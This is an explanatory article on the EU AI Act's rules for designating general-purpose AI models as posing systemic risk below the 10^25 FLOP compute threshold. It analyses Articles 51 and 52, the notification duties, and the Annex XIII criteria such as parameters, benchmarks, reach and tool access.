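# EU designation of AI models as posing systemic risk below the compute threshold

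## How the AI Act sorts general-purpose models

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates AI by use, banning a small number of practices and setting strict requirements for AI in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and migration. Chapter V regulates the general-purpose models on which developers build many of those applications, with heavier duties for the most capable models. The Act's first test for identifying these is the amount of computation used in training. If a model's training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the Act presumes that it belongs in a stricter class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". This presumption does not cover a model trained with less computation, even if it is as capable as models above the threshold.

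The Act also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, place an individual model in the stricter systemic-risk class, however much computation its training took. This decision is called a designation.

### Models, providers and training compute

Article 3(63) of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems and applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Act therefore covers only models on the EU market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

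The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Article 2 covers providers based inside or outside the Union (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of computer arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Even official documents sometimes confuse this total with a speed, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would take about 116 days to reach 10^25 operations. Digital Magazin cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that training Meta's Llama 3 405B, a large open model, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

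The same article also gives a lower threshold of about 10^23 FLOP, at which a model counts as general-purpose unless it only does a narrow task such as transcribing speech or forecasting the weather. On those figures, most of the models that could enter the stricter class only by designation fall between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP.

Whether a model crosses the compute threshold can depend on which computation is counted. The total includes all computation meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. The legislators give pre-training (the long first pass over the data), synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning as examples. That description does not cover the computation a model uses to answer users after release.

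### What changes for a provider in the stricter class

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to draw up technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. These duties largely concern documentation and disclosure, and none requires the provider to find out whether its model could help someone plan a biological attack.

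Article 55 adds that kind of duty for systemic-risk models. The news site Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists what the provider must do:

- evaluate the model, which includes adversarial testing (organised attempts to find its weak points and ways to misuse it);
- assess the risks and reduce them;
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
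- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Systemic risks are large-scale harms. The Brussels Times, reporting on a Commission statement, lists examples such as cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, humans losing control of a model, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

Designation would add more duties for a provider that releases its model under an open-source licence than for other providers. Such a provider is exempt from some of the documentation duties on certain conditions, as Arab 48 explains, but the exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. If its model were designated, the provider would therefore lose the exemption as well as take on the Article 55 duties. The copyright policy and training summary requirements apply to open models in either class.

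The voluntary code of practice of 10 July 2025, which independent experts wrote to help providers comply, follows the same division. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all providers, while its safety and security chapter covers those with systemic-risk models. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

Unless a capable model below the compute threshold is classified as posing systemic risk, the Act requires its provider to document the model but not to assess its risks or report incidents. The provider may do both voluntarily, but the Commission cannot demand them under Article 55.

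### Two paths into the stricter class

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Point (a) requires high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. These must be established using technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. Point (b) requires a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII. The compute threshold of 10^25 appears only in the article's next paragraph, where it creates a presumption that a model meets point (a).

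Compute is thus only evidence that a model meets the condition. On a plain reading, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP whose measured capabilities match those of the most advanced models already satisfies point (a), and its provider must notify the Commission without waiting for a decision. Relying on providers to do so would be unwise, because Article 51 specifies no benchmark or score by which a provider below the threshold could determine that its model qualifies, and the provider has little incentive to volunteer. Point (b) therefore matters more for most models below 10^25 FLOP.

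| | Compute presumption | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 51(1)(a) and 51(2) | Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) |
| What sets it off | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | A Commission decision, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel |
| What the outcome turns on | A count of operations | Capabilities or impact equivalent to point (a), in light of the Annex XIII criteria |
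| Who moves first | The provider, by notification | The Commission or the scientific panel |
| How a provider can object | With arguments that accompany the notification | With a request for reassessment, six months after the decision at the earliest |
| Which models it can reach | Only those above the line | Any general-purpose AI model |

The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure for the first path. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. A company planning a large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run is over. With the notification, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects these arguments as unconvincing, the model stays in the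 systemic-risk class. The Commission may also classify a model that it discovers itself when the provider has not notified it.

A provider whose model is above the compute threshold has to argue that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. Below the threshold there is no presumption, so the Commission has to justify designation using facts about the particular model.

### Why the legislators wanted both

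*Recital 111*, a part of the Act's preamble available on the European Commission's website, explains the reasoning. The legislators held that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and a regulator would ideally measure those capabilities directly. They used compute as a proxy, which is convenient because a provider can estimate it in advance and nobody has to agree on a test. But they called it only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and limited even that claim to the state of the art when the Act entered into force.

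The compute threshold only approximates a model's capabilities. It can catch a model that used a great deal of compute to little effect, in which case the provider has a right to object. It can also miss a model that reached the same capabilities as those above the threshold with less compute. Digital Magazin objects that an efficient design below the threshold may produce more dangerous capabilities than a wasteful one just above it. To correct for such misses, the legislators introduced designation "to complement this system", covering models with capabilities or an impact equivalent to those that the threshold captures.

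Two further remarks in the recital support designating a model even after its training has ended. First, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only once it is on the market or other companies start to work with it. The training compute figure will not reflect such discoveries. Second, a model may present systemic risk through its reach, meaning how widely people and businesses in the EU use it, and reach has no fixed relation to training compute.

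The legislators also described 10^25 as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, and they wanted benchmarks to supplement it. The European Commission says in its published questions and answers on general-purpose models that any update would aim to keep the threshold focused on "the most advanced models". The Commission could change the value or introduce additional thresholds.

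Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the compute threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Many of those would no longer be at the frontier. The natural remedy is to raise the threshold, but this would make designation more important, because more models would fall below the threshold and some of those might be dangerous for reasons that have little to do with size.

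### Who applies the rules, and since when

The Commission decides how to classify models. Its AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models from day to day. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, advises the AI Office and can send it a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning about a particular model.

Chapter V and its duties have applied since 2 August 2025, so the Commission has been able to designate models since that date. Its power to fine their providers began a year later, on 2 August 2026, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms. Since then, the Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The 7% figure in some press accounts,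 including Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), is the Act's overall ceiling and applies to prohibited practices. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transitional period until 2 August 2027 under Article 111.

The AI Office began using its powers within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluation, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries. Such requests check whether providers fulfil their existing duties and do not change a model's classification.

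### Amendments up to December 2026

The rules on classification have not changed since legislators adopted the Act. The only large revision so far is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force three days after its publication, on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not delay those for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act in 43 points, none of which changes Articles 51, 52, 53 or 55, or Annex XIII. The Commission's online edition marks every passage that the Omnibus altered, and it has no marks in Article 51 or Article 52.

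A few changes nearby have some bearing on designation. A new paragraph in Article 64 entitles the AI Office to adequate resources for enforcement, though subject to the budget procedure. Another point simplifies the fees that member states may have to pay when they call on the panel's experts. The revised Article 97 keeps in place the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts, which are legal acts by which the Commission alone can adjust details of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. (Either institution can extend that period by another three.)

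The Commission can, by delegated act, change the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators under Article 51(3), and specify and update the Annex XIII criteria under Article 52(4). There is no sign in public sources up to early December 2026 that it has used either power. The online edition of the AI Act still gave the threshold as 10^25 on 23 November, but its text is based on a consolidation of 27 July and might not include a later act. An act that the Commission sent to Parliament and the Council after early September could hardly be in force by early December unless both had said early that they would not object.

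The Commission has considered updating the compute threshold. In August 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that national governments would be briefed the following month. Bertuzzi wrote that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Annex XIII criteria have received less attention. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note in which the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and lowered the priority of the systemic-risk criteria. A designation today would therefore have to use the criteria as legislators wrote them in 2024.

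## What "equivalent capabilities or impact" means

To designate a model, the Commission must find that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)" of Article 51(1). Point (a) is about high-impact capabilities, so the test depends on how the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" and the related term "systemic risk". These definitions leave it unclear whether a model slightly behind the frontier can qualify, and whether a mediocre model can qualify because millions of people use it.

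### The wording of the test

Under Article 3(64), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a model has high-impact capabilities if they "match or exceed" those "recorded" in the "most advanced" general-purpose AI models. Whether a model meets this definition therefore depends on what other models can do. The definition does not specify a test score or list dangerous skills.

The word "recorded" suggests that someone must have observed the capability in the models used for comparison, although the Act creates no register of such observations. The comparison also covers only general-purpose AI models as the Act defines them, so a company's unreleased research model would not raise the level that other models must match.

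It is less clear in how many areas a model has to match the most advanced ones. A model might equal them at hacking and trail far behind in everything else. According to Recital 111, the tools for assessing high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors of generality", which favours a comparison of overall ability. But Article 3(64) does not expressly require one.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, divide the definition into three elements, which amount to the following:

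- the risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models;
- it has a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
- it can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

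Article 51(1)(b) is awkward to combine with these definitions. It requires an impact equivalent to "those set out in point (a)", but point (a) sets out only capabilities, so the Commission has no impact to compare with. Recital 111 has a clearer comparison, with the models "captured by the set threshold", meaning those above 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, uses a third comparison, describing designation as being for models with an impact equivalent to that of "the most advanced models".

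The choice of comparison matters because the threshold captures every model above 10^25 FLOP, including some that fell behind the frontier long ago. A small model can equal one of those much more easily than it can equal the best model available. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so the Commission could defend a designation more easily if it showed equivalence with the frontier. For impact, though, a court would have good reason to consult the recital, since the article itself gives no point of comparison.

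The word "equivalent" is also hard to interpret for capabilities, because a model that matches the most advanced models already meets point (a), and a decision under point (b) would add nothing. The phrase must therefore cover something that "match or exceed" does not. The most natural explanation is that the two points require different evidence. Point (a) requires technical tools such as benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Under point (b), the Commission considers the Annex XIII criteria, which include facts such as the size of the training data and the tools the model can use. The Commission could then infer high capability from several kinds of evidence when no single test establishes it. Another possible, looser reading is that a model qualifies if its capabilities differ from those of the frontier models but matter as much. The Commission has not said which reading it prefers.

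### Three routes and the duty to notify

A model can also enter the systemic-risk class without meeting the compute presumption or being designated. Under Article 51(1)(a), it qualifies if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, however little compute its training took, and no decision is needed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) confirm that a model belongs to the class from the moment it meets either condition in Article 51(1), and that its provider must comply with the relevant duties from then on.

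Whether the provider of such a model must also notify the Commission is disputed territory. Article 52(1) imposes the duty when a model meets "the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", and that condition is about capabilities. Read plainly, the duty therefore applies below the threshold too. The European Commission summarises the article in the same way on its own website, where the duty begins once a model "meets the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities". (The website warns that its summaries have no legal force.)

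In its guidelines, however, the European Commission interprets the duty to notify more narrowly. A provider must notify when its model meets a requirement "leading to the presumption" of high-impact capabilities. Until a delegated act adds others, the Commission recognises only two such requirements. One is the compute threshold. The other applies to a company that modifies someone else's model, if the original has high-impact capabilities and the modification is large enough. A provider that trained its own model with less than 10^25 FLOP therefore does not have to notify, even if the model is as capable as the best. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines goes further and calls the whole of Article 51(1)(a) the "compute threshold condition", a label that omits the capability route.

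The narrow view is hard to reconcile with the first sentence of Article 52(1), but it is practical. The two-week deadline suits a figure like compute, which a company can predict because it allocates the hardware before training starts, the reason the legislators gave in Recital 112. A company can less easily predict how its model will compare with competitors' models. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But the Commission alone enforces these rules, and it has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider below the threshold is unlikely to be fined for failing to notify.

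A company may therefore have a model in the systemic-risk class, owe all the duties of Article 55, and have no obligation to tell anyone. It may not even know that its model is in the class, since there is still no official benchmark to check against. A delegated act could fix this by adding a benchmark score that triggers the presumption in the same way as compute. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), proposes a way to derive such a score. Until such an act is adopted, a capable model below the threshold will in practice be treated as part of the class only if the Commission designates it.

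### Models that already qualified

The Act uses "designate" for two different decisions. The first is a finding of equivalence under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4), which places a model in the systemic-risk class for the first time. The second concerns a model that was already in the class. Under Recital 113 (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page), the Commission can act when it learns that a model meets the requirements, if this had previously "not been known" or the provider had failed to notify the Commission. The legal basis for this second decision is the last sentence of Article 52(1).

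If a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and does not notify the European Commission, a later Commission decision only confirms a status the model already had. According to the Commission, the provider's duties then date back to when the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and the provider may be fined for failing to notify. When the Commission instead designates a model because it has equivalent capabilities or impact, the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider has done nothing wrong before then. Only a provider in this second situation has an express right to request a reassessment, because Article 52(5) is limited to designations under Article 52(4).

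A model below the threshold that matches the frontier could fit either description. It meets point (a), and nobody knew, so the wording of Recital 113 covers it. The Commission could try to backdate the provider's duties on that basis, but it would have to go beyond its own guidelines, which describe this kind of decision only for providers that breached their duty to notify. Designation under Article 52(4) is more sensible, because the Commission would rely on much the same evidence and the provider would not have to answer for a period when it could not have known that its model qualified.

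The routes also differ in who has to prove what. A provider that contests the compute presumption must substantiate its objection. On the capability route, the Commission must first show that the model matches the most advanced models. For a designation, the Commission must substantiate equivalence using the Annex XIII criteria.

### A model that equals last year's best

A company might release a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that performs as well as the best model from a year ago but clearly worse than today's best. Whether the model has high-impact capabilities depends on what "most advanced" refers to.

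The European Commission expects the bar to rise as capabilities increase and risks evolve, and does not consider the definition to refer to "a fixed level of capabilities". When a provider contests the compute presumption, the Commission will ask whether its model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". The text of the Act supports this view well, because a model that several others have overtaken is no longer among the "most advanced" in any ordinary sense. Article 51(3) also requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art". In its questions and answers, the Commission adds a policy reason, which is that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. A capability that was alarming when it first appeared may be manageable once defences have improved.

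On the other reading, a capability once recorded at the frontier continues to count. Article 3(64) compares a model's capabilities with those already "recorded" in the most advanced models. Last year's best model was the most advanced when it was tested, and later releases don't change those results. This reading also fits the purpose of the rules better. A model that can help an amateur produce a pathogen is just as able to do so after a competitor releases a stronger one. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, which would make little sense if the model dropped out of the class whenever a few better ones arrived.

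Other parts of the Act give limited guidance, since the legislators expected the compute threshold to change over time but did not say in which direction. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that better algorithms produce more capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also note that better algorithms and cheaper computing bring companies with fewer resources within the threshold's scope, which is a reason to raise it. The choice depends on whether the threshold is meant to track a fixed level of danger, which tends to favour a lower number, or to single out frontier models, which tends to favour a higher one.

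The better reading of Article 3(64) is that the bar for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve. If matching any model that was once among the most advanced were enough, a model as good as the best of 2019 would have high-impact capabilities today, and the term would cover almost every model on the market. That reading could avoid this result only by adding a cut-off date, and the Act contains none.

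But a rising bar has drawbacks, which Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh call the "moving target problem". In their account, new releases cause older frontier models to lose their status even though their risks and uses have not changed, and when progress slows it becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced. The first effect is probably weaker in practice than they suggest. The compute presumption continues to apply to an older model above the threshold. A designated model stays in the class until the Commission reassesses it, and the provider can request this only after six months and with new reasons. Better models might be such a reason, but the Commission would still have to judge the older model by the Annex XIII criteria, and the model could remain in the class because it has many users.

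The problem is more serious for new models. In the example, last year's best model may have used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, in which case the presumption keeps it in the class. The new model has the same capabilities but remains outside because it used an eighth of the compute. There seems to be little reason for its provider to have fewer duties. The Commission could remove the difference by relying on Recital 111 to designate the new model, since its capabilities are equivalent to those of a model that the threshold captures. The provider would reply that Article 51(1)(b) refers to the capabilities in point (a), not to the threshold. This argument is reasonable, and no court has ruled on it.

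### Whether the Commission must also show a risk

Hacker and colleagues argue that, to be classified, a model must have high-impact capabilities and also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise the class would include every frontier model, even one that could not cause systemic harm because, for example, it had near-perfect guardrails.

Under Article 51(1), a model belongs to the class if it meets "any of the following conditions", and point (a), on high-impact capabilities, contains no separate requirement of risk. In Recital 111, the legislators also treated a model with high-impact capabilities as one that presents systemic risks. The European Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the class, because the underlying risks remain and the provider must keep assessing and reducing them. This seems right, since safeguards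 can fail and an Article 55 duty to maintain them is most useful for models that depend on them.

Still, Article 52(2) gives the argument some support. It allows a provider to show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks even though it meets point (a). That would be impossible if capability and risk were the same thing, and the Commission accepts that such cases may exist. Under the Act, a model that meets point (a) is presumed to present systemic risks unless the provider shows otherwise. Article 52(4) contains no such presumption for designation. It empowers the Commission to designate a model "as presenting systemic risks", so a decision that established only the model's capabilities would be open to challenge. The Commission would do well to explain in the decision how the model meets each part of Article 3(65).

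### Whether wide use alone is enough

The other half of the test, "or an impact", matters most for models that are popular but unremarkable. An example would be a model two years behind the frontier that runs a chatbot used by tens of millions of Europeans every week. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the JRC, explains why a regulator might worry about such a model. A chatbot influences what its users read and how they think about it. A slight political or cultural bias, or a tendency to give misleading answers about climate change, does little to any one person but can shift public opinion when it affects millions of conversations. This can happen even if the model is not especially capable and nobody misuses it.

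Röttger and colleagues don't claim that these harms are as severe as those from frontier capabilities, and they consider it implausible that reach alone could cause a catastrophe. But they think the risks from reach are almost certainly materialising already, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic risks are.

There is a good textual case for designating a model on its impact alone. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or" impact. Under Recital 111, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Two of the seven Annex XIII criteria concern the number of users. The European Commission also accepts in its questions and answers that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding" (scaffolding is the software around a model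 that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps).

Article 3(65) is the main obstacle to designating a model based on its reach alone. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, and mentions reach only later, as one way such a risk can have a significant impact on the market. A widely used model without high-impact capabilities would meet only the later part of the definition. The Commission can't ignore the definition, because Article 52(4) requires a model that presents systemic risks, and a recital can't change what the definition says.

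How big an obstacle this is depends on the meaning of "specific to". Hacker and colleagues distinguish three possibilities:

- The phrase could refer to categories of risk that exist only in the most advanced models. This would exclude nearly everything, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- It could refer to the level of risk. A risk would then be systemic if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others, as may be the case for help with biological weapons.
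- It could cover any risk from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too. Writing text is such a capability, so the biased chatbot would qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would like the last of these to be the law but conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails. That reading fits Article 3(2), which defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. It leaves the chatbot outside the definition, unless the most advanced models are considerably more biased than it is. Hacker and colleagues consider that outcome a mistake by the legislators. They mention that people have used image models well behind the frontier to create fake nude pictures of others, and argue that such harm can be systemic regardless of how advanced the model is.

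The Commission's own guidelines are not entirely consistent. They allow a provider to show that its model presents no systemic risks by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. If that is always true, reach alone can never be enough for designation. But the guidelines also state that the Commission may later designate the same model under Annex XIII, even after accepting the provider's argument. This could be a precaution in case the model improves, or it could mean that the Commission regards impact as a separate ground that does not depend on high-impact capabilities.

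Most of those who have studied reach as a regulatory measure want to combine it with other criteria. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing training compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. Röttger and colleagues find it legally feasible to take reach into account but propose it as one criterion among others. They warn that a criterion based only on reach would cover more providers, might draw attention away from the risks of frontier capabilities, and would require the regulator to have expertise in both reach and capabilities. They leave open whether the benefits would outweigh these drawbacks.

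Reach on its own is therefore a weak basis for a designation. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of all the criteria in Annex XIII, and the annex's presumption based on the number of business users covers only one of them, high impact on the internal market. Reach is more useful to the Commission in a closer case, such as the model that equals last year's best. If that model also had tens of millions of users in the EU, the Commission could argue that its capabilities and reach together give it an impact equivalent to that of the models above the threshold. It could then link the risk to capabilities that were recently at the frontier, as Article 3(65) seems to require. For the outdated chatbot, the Commission would have to persuade a court that the "or" in Recital 111 outweighs the definition in Article 3(65).

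## The Annex XIII criteria, from model size to number of users

To show that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces in full. Criteria (a) to (c) concern what went into the model, (d) and (e) concern what it can do, and (f) and (g) concern how many businesses and people use it.

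| | What the Commission must consider | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | The provider, or anyone if the model is public |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | The provider |
| (c) | Training compute in FLOP, or a combination of estimates such as cost, time and energy | The provider; outsiders can estimate |
| (d) | Types of input and output, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each | Anyone who can use the model |
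| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | The provider and independent testers |
| (f) | Impact on the internal market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users established in the Union | The companies that offer access to the model |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | The companies that offer access to the model |

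### How the list works

The annex provides that the Commission "shall take into account" these criteria, so it has to consider every one of them, including those that count against designation. A provider could challenge a decision that left one out. But the annex sets no weights or minimum scores, and a model does not need to meet a certain number of the criteria. Under Recital 111, the Commission should make an overall assessment. A model with few parameters and little training compute can qualify on its test results, if the Commission explains why these outweigh its small size. This flexibility means that a provider cannot tell in advance whether the Commission is likely to designate its model.

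It is debatable whether the Commission may also rely on facts outside the list, such as poor safeguards or a provider's decision to publish the model's weights (the files containing its parameters, with which anyone can run and modify it). The list is not expressly exhaustive, but Article 52(4) empowers the Commission to designate a model "on the basis of" the Annex XIII criteria, which suggests that the main reasons must come from them. Many other facts will fit under one of the criteria anyway. For instance, publishing the weights makes a model easier to adapt, and adaptability is part of criterion (e).

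The Commission can amend the annex by delegated act, but Article 52(4) limits this power to "specifying and updating" the existing criteria. It could specify which parameters count, or change the figure of 10,000 business users. Adding a new criterion would be harder to defend. LexisNexis was unsure whether the low priority of the systemic-risk criteria for 2026 ruled out an act that year.

The list was much shorter until late in the negotiations. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a compromise text of 28 November for the talks with the European Parliament, had only three criteria: the number of parameters or the quality or size of the data set, the cost of training, and performance benchmarks. All three concern size or general performance. The final annex added modalities, autonomy and tools, which are the most useful criteria for a small model that is dangerous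 for some particular reason.

### Parameters, data and compute

Criterion (a) measures a model's size by its parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The annex does not specify which parameters to count, and for some models the choice changes the figure more than tenfold. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and a routing mechanism selects a few of them for each piece of text. Such a model might have 600 billion parameters in total but use only 40 billion, its active parameters, at any one step. A provider that wanted to avoid designation would naturally quote the lower figure. The total largely determines how much memory the model needs, and the active parameters determine how much computation each step takes, but neither measures how capable the model is.

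Criterion (b) concerns the training data. Its suggested unit, the token, is a fragment of text such as a word or part of a word. Token counts can be hard to compare because developers split text in different ways, and tokens of images or proteins represent something different from tokens of text. The total also depends on whether a provider counts the tokens in its data set or those the model saw in training, since a model may go through the same data several times.

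For small models, the quality of the data may matter more than the quantity. A developer can train a small model on carefully selected texts, or on examples written by a stronger model, and get far better results than expected from the number of tokens. There is no agreed unit for quality. The Commission could infer it from a model's unusually good performance for its size, but it would then be counting test results twice, because criterion (e) already covers them.

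Criterion (c) is training compute. A common rule of thumb connects it with the first two criteria:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from the operations per parameter for each training token, about two to process the token and about four to correct the parameters. If the model in the example was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold. An outsider who mistakenly used the total number of parameters would get 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the threshold.

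The formula also shows that model size, data size and compute are not independent. A model with few active parameters and an ordinary amount of data necessarily has low compute. The Commission would be wrong to treat these as three separate reasons against designation, and a provider should not be able to present them that way.

For a model below the threshold, criterion (c) will nearly always count against designation, but less strongly the closer the model is to the threshold. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP used almost as much compute as some models above the threshold, while one trained with 10^23 FLOP used a hundredth of the threshold.

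If the FLOP figure is missing, the annex allows the Commission to use a combination of other variables, such as the estimated cost, duration and energy consumption of the training. Each can mislead on its own. Costs depend on the price of chips and electricity, and companies differ in whether they include salaries and failed experiments. The duration means little without the number of chips, since ten thousand chips might do in ten days what a thousand would do in a hundred. Energy consumption can mislead because newer chips perform more operations with the same energy. Using several estimates together is sensible because a mistake in one may be noticed when it disagrees with the others.

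Most providers should have all these figures. The draft by the Council of the EU already required providers to include the number of parameters, the training data and the FLOP used in their technical documentation, and the Act as adopted has a similar list. But providers of open-source models below the threshold can be exempt from that duty, so the Commission may have to rely on outside estimates for the models it would need to examine. It can send providers formal requests for information, which Mondaq describes as a way to verify compliance with Articles 53 and 55. A provider might object that requesting facts to support a designation goes beyond that purpose.

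### Input and output modalities

A model's modalities are the kinds of data it takes in and produces, such as text, images, sound or video. Anyone who can use the model can identify them, but they are weak evidence of capability, since a model may handle several modalities and perform badly in all of them.

Criterion (d) refers to "state of the art thresholds" for high-impact capabilities in each modality. There are no such thresholds yet, and the only compute threshold in Article 51 is the same for text, image and video models. The reference is still relevant to how many areas a model has to match the frontier in. If each modality can have its own threshold, it makes sense to compare a video model with the best video models, even if it writes much worse than the best language models. A provider could reply that, under Recital 111, the tools for assessing capabilities should predict generality.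 These points can both be true, because a model has to be fairly general to fall under Chapter V at all, and the comparison by modality comes afterwards.

The criterion also mentions the "specific type of inputs and outputs", with biological sequences as its example. These are strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins. The annex is right to separate them from the broad modality, because a description such as "text to text" can hide a great deal. A DNA sequence is a text in a four-letter alphabet, and a model can learn from such sequences without having any modality that an ordinary chatbot lacks. The Commission would need to look at the training data and test the outputs to find out. (Whether a specialised biological model is general enough to be designated is a separate question.)

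### Benchmarks, autonomy and tools

Criterion (e) covers the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, and is probably the most important criterion for a small but capable model. Providers usually test their own models and may choose tests that suit them. Outsiders with access can run further tests, so the Commission depends less on the provider for evaluation results than for information about data or compute. Comparing a model's scores with those of frontier models is a technical problem, and a study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a statistical solution.

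The criterion lists several properties for the Commission to consider, all of them hard to define precisely. One is the number of tasks a model can do without additional training, which depends on what counts as a task. Translation from French and translation from German could count as one task or two, and a long list of very similar tasks would make a narrow model look general.

Adaptability is a model's ability to learn new and distinct tasks. A developer can often teach a model a new skill by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on examples) or by putting examples in the prompt. A test of the model as released can therefore understate what it could do after a skilled user has worked on it for a week. This matters especially for a model with public weights, because the provider cannot control who fine-tunes it or for what purpose.

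"Scalability" could mean that a model improves when it has more computation to work on a problem, or that someone can run many copies of it at once. In the second sense, a small model may score higher than a large one because each copy costs less to run. Its size would then count against designation under criterion (a) but for it under criterion (e). The overall assessment allows for such conflicts, but the Commission would have to explain which effect it considers more important.

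Autonomy is roughly how far a model can pursue a goal without a person directing each step. It is closely tied to the last item in the criterion, "the tools it has access to", which might include a web browser, a program that runs code or the controls of laboratory equipment. A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. To act, it needs an agent program that passes it information, carries out the actions it chooses, returns the results and repeats until the task is finished.

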